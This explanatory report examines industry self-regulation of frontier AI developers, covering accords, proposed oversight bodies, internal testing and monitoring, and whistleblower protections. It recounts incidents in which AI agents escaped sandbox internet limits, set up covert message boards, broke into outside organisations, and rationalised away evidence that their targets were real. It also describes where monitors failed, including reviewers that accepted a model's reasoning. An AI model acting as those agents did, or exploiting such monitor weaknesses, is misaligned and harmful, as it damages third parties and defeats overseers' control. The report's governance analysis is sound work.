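# Industry-run oversight and professional self-monitoring as governance for AI risks

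## What industry-run oversight is and why it is proposed for AI

Industry-run oversight means that AI companies are monitored, checked or given rules by the companies themselves, by their staff, or by bodies they fund and govern. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Supporters think the people who build these systems are best placed to notice when one becomes dangerous. Critics answer that the same people have a financial interest in selling them. Both have a point, so most of the argument is about how much outside control to add, and where.

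The US government officially backs industry-run oversight. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord formalises self-regulation as the US government's response to a series of AI safety failures.

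A case from earlier that year shows why the idea is appealing. Anthropic was training a model it would name Claude Mythos Preview, and was worried enough by early signs of its strength to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, according to its system card (a developer's published report on a new model). Testers at the company then found that the model could discover and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to a program's own developers) in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ability, which nobody had set out to build, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a machine remotely, left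 it running overnight, and had a working attack by morning.

It was up to Anthropic to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model would not be released generally. It would go first to a group of large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Public officials depended on what the company showed them. Anthropic let some government organisations test the model, and it briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

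A government office with nobody inside Anthropic could hardly have found the ability first, and the company's handling of it looks careful. But Anthropic also admitted in the system card that, late in its testing, it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. If its staff had missed them, few outsiders could have pointed them out.

The written policy in this story is a safety framework, a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as voluntary. The outside groups that tested the model were external evaluators, people or organisations from outside a company who test its models or check its safeguards. An auditor has the narrower job of checking the company against a stated standard. Companies tend not to distinguish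 clearly between the two in their promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories agreed to an "independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could perhaps keep that promise by using an evaluator who doesn't check it against any standard.

### From self-policing to a state regulator

The proposed arrangements differ in how much say people outside the company have. The one with the least outside control is at the top of the table.

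| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company policing itself | The company | Its staff, and outsiders it invites | Only the company's own managers and board |
| Voluntary club | The members together | Each member, mostly for itself | Other members, through reputation, contracts and pressure |
| Industry body with its own sanctions | The body, which its members govern | The body's examiners, or auditors it approves | The body, by withdrawing membership or certification |
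| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | The SRO, with a government agency's approval | The SRO's examiners, while the agency examines the SRO | The SRO or the agency, with appeal to the courts |
| Government regulator | The legislature and the agency | The agency, or evaluators it accepts | The agency and the courts |

A company that polices itself can also rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it adopted a third version of its safety framework. If the company joins a voluntary industry group, its peers may disapprove of such changes. The best-known group is the Frontier Model Forum, launched by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (CNN, 2023). *Beyond Training* (2026) groups the Forum with the companies' own frameworks and with developers' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. In all of these arrangements, the participants set the standards, and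 enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms.

To impose its own sanctions, an industry body needs something it can withdraw from a company. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists membership, certification and access to a market as candidates. Losing one of these matters only as much as customers, insurers or government buyers value it. For example, losing a certificate could greatly affect a company's annual results if a federal agency requires it before buying software. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body of this general kind, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account yet of its enforcement powers.

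*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) defines a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) as a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Membership is compulsory, so a company cannot escape the rules by resigning. The industry funds the body, and the agency can direct or veto what it does. Congress has used this form for futures trading, the electricity grid, horse racing and securities brokers. Most of the AI proposals are modeled on the SRO for securities brokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

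An ordinary regulator would write all the rules instead of the industry. Australia's government announced plans for one on 10 November 2026, but there is no draft bill yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with "significant penalties" for companies that don't comply. TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a US agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

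Government oversight of AI can still rely on industry. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry. The White House has drawn up a framework for vetting models before release, but companies may choose whether to take part. In August 2026 the administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

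Any of the private arrangements can have a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can act itself if industry-run oversight fails. The Cato Institute quotes an old comparison from American securities regulation, in which the backstop is a loaded shotgun that the government keeps behind the door and hopes never to use. AI companies learned in June 2026 that they faced such a backstop. After researchers at Amazon got round a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released days before, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 under export controls. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide and restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that in its view had no rules, protocol or playbook. The threat of such action gives companies a reason to behave well but very little guidance about what that requires.

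### Why give the work to insiders

Advocates of industry-run oversight usually begin with information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders can find out. Thomas says companies hold details of training data, training techniques, safety evaluations and capability assessments. Some of this information is proprietary, and some is know-how that only staff have. Governments struggle to hire people who could interpret it because a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate. A regulator also cannot judge the danger from a company's plans alone. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released, so whoever tests it first has the first chance to notice a dangerous capability. The objection is that the information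 gap also lets a company choose what outsiders hear, and that a law could narrow the gap by making companies announce large training runs and hand over their test results.

Another argument for industry-run oversight is the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules made for it. Carlini and colleagues tested how often Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That was true, but a statute based on it would soon have been out of date. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same speed, salaries and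 access to industry experts as an industry-run body, though he doubts that it would in practice.

The remaining reason is competition. A company that tests for longer releases later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation when it dropped a safety guarantee early in 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Thomas). Thomas adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as a free-rider problem. Every developer gains if the industry avoids an accident like Three Mile Island, which damaged public trust in nuclear power in 1979, but each would rather its rivals bore the cost of avoiding it. Firms therefore need some way of policing each other. They cannot just agree to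 go slower, because antitrust law restricts deals between rivals. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats that restriction as the central legal limit on self-regulation. The objection is that competition is an argument for a rule that binds everyone, and a state can impose such a rule without letting the industry write it.

These three reasons do not all support the same arrangement. If the problem is information asymmetry, insiders have to be involved, but lending engineers to a public agency might be enough. Competition is a reason to doubt single-company frameworks and voluntary clubs, since competitive pressure is what leads companies to break their promises. The pacing argument assumes that the companies' speed is fixed, whereas *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes building systems faster than anyone can check them as a choice. On balance, the three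 reasons make a much better case for putting industry expertise inside a binding scheme than for leaving oversight to the companies.

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University quoted in City Journal, writes that companies adopt voluntary governance partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Such governance can still be genuine, but this motive suggests that companies will keep it up for about as long as the threat of intervention lasts.

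### Accountability, capture and expertise

Oversight by any group can be judged by whether a company must answer for its decisions, whose interests the rules serve, and whether the overseers understand what they are checking.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, though people tend to forget the consequence. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which a good written record can provide by itself. They write that if the record can change nothing, the name on it "is decoration". By this measure, the Mythos Preview system card is a long and fairly candid explanation to readers who have no regular power to overrule it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that at most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would not automatically be accountable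 either. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the criticism that SROs in finance are opaque, unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong to government, but argues that one may suit AI anyway.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement come to serve the interests of the regulated companies. It can happen without bribes, and it can begin with how a law defines a term such as "frontier developer". Thomas would start by including any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations used in training. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Because the threshold determines who bears the costs of the rules and who votes on them, established companies would have an interest in moving it, so Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency. More broadly, Tom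 Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in remarks quoted by TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover ...".

Expertise means that whoever does the checking has both the skill and the access needed to catch what the company missed or left out. In April 2026, CISA was short of both. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, Axios reported, and it did not have access to the model. Most of the people who know the most about frontier models work for frontier developers, or did until recently, so an overseer that hires them gains knowledge but also takes on some risk of capture.

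### Timeline

- 26 July 2023: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- June 2026: US export controls force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for two weeks.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms work on a joint industry body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
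- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord.
- 10 November 2026: Australia's government announces plans for mandatory rules and a regulator to enforce them.

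## How a company's own experts look for new dangers

A company's search for dangerous capabilities starts from its safety framework, which sets a threshold for each capability at which the company must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

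Staff then run tests during training and again before release. To find out the most a model can do, they often switch off safeguards that customers would meet. One such test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Other tests check alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before the company's own staff could use it.

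Companies have chosen different triggers for a full round of testing. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for one when a model's "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for how efficiently the company used it) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements to an existing model had accumulated. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on regular tests with alert thresholds, set so that a model would cross them some time before it became dangerous. Both companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI now ties its reviews to a model's stage of development and release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

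Managers decide whether to stop. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave it to internal councils.

Crossing a threshold can change how a company monitors a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had until then required monitoring of Astra's training and tests, and it now required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools such as a web browser. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*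 (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defines these thresholds, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical.

Some of this process is now subject to law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links it to California's frontier AI statute and the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. This leaves a gap, because the worst incidents of 2026 involved models in testing.

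Findings about a single model usually go into its system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it rates the danger from its models as a whole. METR, an outside evaluation group, has since reviewed one of these reports. In a report covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk after a series of incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". This is candid, but it also shows how much the rating depends on the company's own judgement. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had run for about two weeks on an exposed access path without the filters that block biological misuse. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes.

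### Watching the customers

Once a model is on the market, staff also look for people who use it to do harm. This differs from testing because the model may be working as its developers intended. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and passed intelligence to the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports.

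Self-monitoring probably works best for catching misuse. Only the company can see its customers' conversations, and catching a spy or a fraudster makes it look vigilant. Even so, case studies of operations that staff caught don't show how many they missed. The incentives are worse when the evidence would count against the company's own model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. These agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and to leave each other notes on what OpenAI calls a message board. Many were stuck on ExploitGym problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they went looking for the answers on other companies' computers without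 being told to.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice. The table follows the chronology that OpenAI gave in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
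| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Security staff took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Rosenbacke and colleagues repeat a shorter account from a scientific panel set up by the UN, in which engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's chronology is more embarrassing because it includes two more warnings between those dates. The staff who investigated on 27 June had worked out that the agents were using a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the crash did not know the board existed.

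The repairs in early July accidentally wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had built another by 8 July and regained internet access that day. They got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

This is hard to blame on a lack of expertise. OpenAI's engineers knew more about these agents than anyone else, and they saw some of the signs early. But the people who saw the signs did not connect them, and each team had an ordinary explanation, such as a noisy test or a broken server. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

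There was more evidence in records that nobody was reading. OpenAI mainly monitored its largest training runs and the models its staff used, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the tests where the incident began. Afterwards, staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. They found that, as training went on, the agents sent each other more unauthorised messages and probed the limits of their environment more often. OpenAI thinks that its training may have reinforced the probing.

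An earlier break-in took longer to come to light than the one in July. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

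### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day they found three incidents, each a break-in at a different real organisation. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner and had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

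Anthropic took about a day to find the three incidents once it looked, but the earliest dated from April. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had overlooked. The set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A rival's disclosure had prompted the first search, and staff discovered the gap in it only because an outside investigator needed the files.

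Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as well. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself on realising that a target was real. By September it had withdrawn the claim about what the models believed, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about themselves. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away good evidence that the systems were real so that they could carry on with the task. The newest model's behaviour had also become much less reassuring, because when staff re-ran it from shortly before it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

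This reflects both well and badly on self-monitoring. Anthropic did the extra experiments and published results that made it look worse, though hardly anyone outside the company could have forced it to. But for more than a month the public had only the more favourable version. During that time, Axios reported, Anthropic was arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

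### Why rare events are hard to catch

Solving the problem with a good enough alarm is harder than it sounds. For simplicity, the calculation below treats the four incidents as four transcripts in a pool of about 141,000, although they were really seven test runs, one of which lay outside the original pool. If an alarm caught all four and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, a rate assumed purely for illustration, it would flag about 141 harmless transcripts along with the four incidents.

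- False alarms: 0.1% of 141,000, or about 141
- Real alarms: 4
- Total: about 145
- Share of alarms that are real: 4 ÷ 145, or about 2.8%

The assumed alarm correctly doesn't flag 99.9% of harmless transcripts, yet about 97 in 100 of its alerts are false. People can read 145 transcripts, but over 481 million transcripts the same error rate would produce about 481,000 false alarms. Anthropic's first pass over that larger set flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, and the company used Claude to review them because there were too many for people to read.

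This may help explain the decision of 27 June. People who investigate alarms for a living learn that most have a harmless cause, and a cybersecurity test looks like a harmless cause of suspicious traffic.

Adding a second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless cases, and its errors were unrelated to the first alarm's, the 141 false alarms would fall to fewer than one. But an AI reviewer can be misled by the same reasoning as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning after the event, and they missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

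OpenAI has built its new system in stages for much the same reason. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how it works:

1. Cheap detectors scan a model's internal activity and accept plenty of false alarms. OpenAI's most important training runs skip this stage and go straight to the next.
2. An AI reviewer reads what the detectors flag, plus a random 5% of what they pass, in case they are missing something.
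3. An AI investigator reconstructs any case that still looks suspicious, and can run code to examine the evidence.

Diario TI also reports that, in sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

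OpenAI tested whether the new system would have helped in July by running it on the agents' recorded behaviour. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident its engineers had already spent weeks studying.

### When a finding stopped the work

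An incident on 20 September 2026 was a fairer test because nobody knew what to look for. An agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to stop. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

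OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models because its safety case had failed. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This one had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the escape on 20 September, but a later review found similar escapes that it had rated as less serious than they were. Mediafax reports that in some of these, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had never got out, although its requests had reached outside services.

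The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During its security work after July, OpenAI had also used AI agents to attack its own training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave limited access to the internet. Training restarted on 1 October with no live internet access.

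OpenAI has since built a central off switch that, according to its *Control Room*, cuts off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. This should fix the mechanical part of September's delay. It will do less to reduce the confusion, because the 35 seconds start only once a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene.

The September pause was the second of the year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks, and as of 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

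These decisions are good evidence that internal findings can stop expensive work, and that safety staff at these companies sometimes win arguments. OpenAI gave up a planned release and 11 days of its most valuable research while competing with companies that had not paused.

Outsiders can't tell how typical these examples are. OpenAI didn't say in its November account which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed or by how much, so nobody outside can check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, passed the same ones. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those interventions were false alarms. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI also hasn't explained what would justify giving models in training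 access to the internet again. The standard of proof is unsettled too. In guidelines quoted by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI publishes some of its failures. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. But the scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI sets the criteria for what to include. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to hold the model back and say so. If managers had received the same test results and released it anyway, OpenAI might not have announced anything.

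## What staff can do when they object, and who answers for the decision

When a company keeps a worrying test result to itself, the public may hear about it only from an employee. Employees who object to a decision can argue against it, refuse to do the work, resign or go public. How much this achieves depends a lot on how easily the company can find someone else to do the work.

In an established profession, it is fairly hard for an employer to get around an objection by giving the work to someone else. If a surgeon refuses to perform an operation the surgeon considers reckless, the hospital can dismiss the surgeon, but a replacement also needs a licence and could lose it for operating. When a researcher refuses to work on a training run, an AI company can give the work to a colleague, who has no licence to lose.

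### How AI staff compare with a profession

An occupation that can police itself usually has a licence that members can lose, a duty to the public that comes before the duty to the employer, a body that disciplines members, and a professional standing that members keep if they are fired. The table compares AI researchers and safety staff with three American occupations.

| Occupation | Licence | Duty to the public | Who disciplines | After dismissal |
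|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Nobody may practise without one | Patients come first | State medical boards | The licence remains valid |
| Engineers | Needed to offer services to the public, but most states exempt manufacturers' own staff | Public safety is paramount | State engineering boards | The licence remains valid |
| Actuaries | No general licence, but insurers need a qualified actuary to certify their reserves | Part of the professional code | A national board investigates, and the actuarial societies punish | The credential remains valid |
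| AI researchers and safety staff | None | Only in voluntary codes | The employer | Reputation only |

Engineering is the closest comparison, and it isn't encouraging. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if a manager overrules them in a way that endangers life. But many of the people who design cars and aircraft have never held a licence, because of the exemption for manufacturers. AI researchers also build their employer's products, so they would probably be exempt too if a state simply extended its engineering law to them.

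An American insurer that replaces the actuary who certifies its reserves generally has to tell the state regulator and disclose any recent disagreements with that actuary. Replacing an actuary who objects therefore draws the regulator's attention to the objection.

AI staff have codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, adopted its current code in 2018. It puts the public good first and calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems. Members must report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code of the IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, requires members to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. It also forbids retaliation against people who report violations.

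Both societies can expel members who break these rules, but nobody needs to belong to either to train an AI model. An expelled researcher could keep the same job, and neither society has any power over the employer. AI staff therefore have a written duty to the public without the licence, discipline or protection that would make it effective.

### What happened when staff objected

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carries its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's spokesman responded that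 the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

This warning looks better in hindsight, since a large company receives many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Even so, the employees had identified the right weakness and told the right people. As reported, the reply didn't dispute the danger and gave the release schedule as the reason for carrying on.

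Staff who object can also be punished for it, or appear to be. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such a case serves as a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody can prove retaliation.

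The best-known objection of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), also left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

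Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process". He was well placed to make this forecast, but it gave a regulator no particular incident to investigate. OpenAI's two employees had pointed to a particular fault, and the public learned of their warning only after the damage was done.

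Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) sees the two men as having judged differently the argument that if a careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. Hubinger's choice to stay keeps an informed critic where he can influence Anthropic's research. It is also some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly, though freedom to criticise a training run does not give them the power to stop it.

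Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind's safety team in July, added a warning a week after Coxon's. According to Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), he thought developing AI safely was possible but would take coordination between companies. His former colleague Josh Engels instead joined the outside evaluation group METR, according to Mint's *Ex-Google DeepMind AI safety researcher Bilal Chughtai warns*. This may be the most practical form of exit, since Engels can still use his expertise to check AI companies.

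Even senior staff cannot solve the problem these people describe. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Both men can easily get a hearing at work, but they went to the government because neither of their companies can slow its rivals.

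The public warnings had some effect. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from staff had produced. Republican senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill with colleagues from both parties. But one of them, John Thune, had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon deserves little credit for it. Within days of the resignation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. President Trump called the industry's appeals for regulation a "hoax".

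### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, so they are a poor fit for AI, where much of what worries staff is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, and said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered him little protection.

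California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

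The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility and some weaker safeguards to late amendments. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

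The two OpenAI employees would have had trouble meeting that standard. Before July, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poorly monitored tests posed a danger on this scale, and executives could have answered that nothing serious had happened yet. This part of SB 53 also would not have covered Coxon's post, because it protects reports to officials and managers but not warnings to the public.

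A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category fits the OpenAI emails well.

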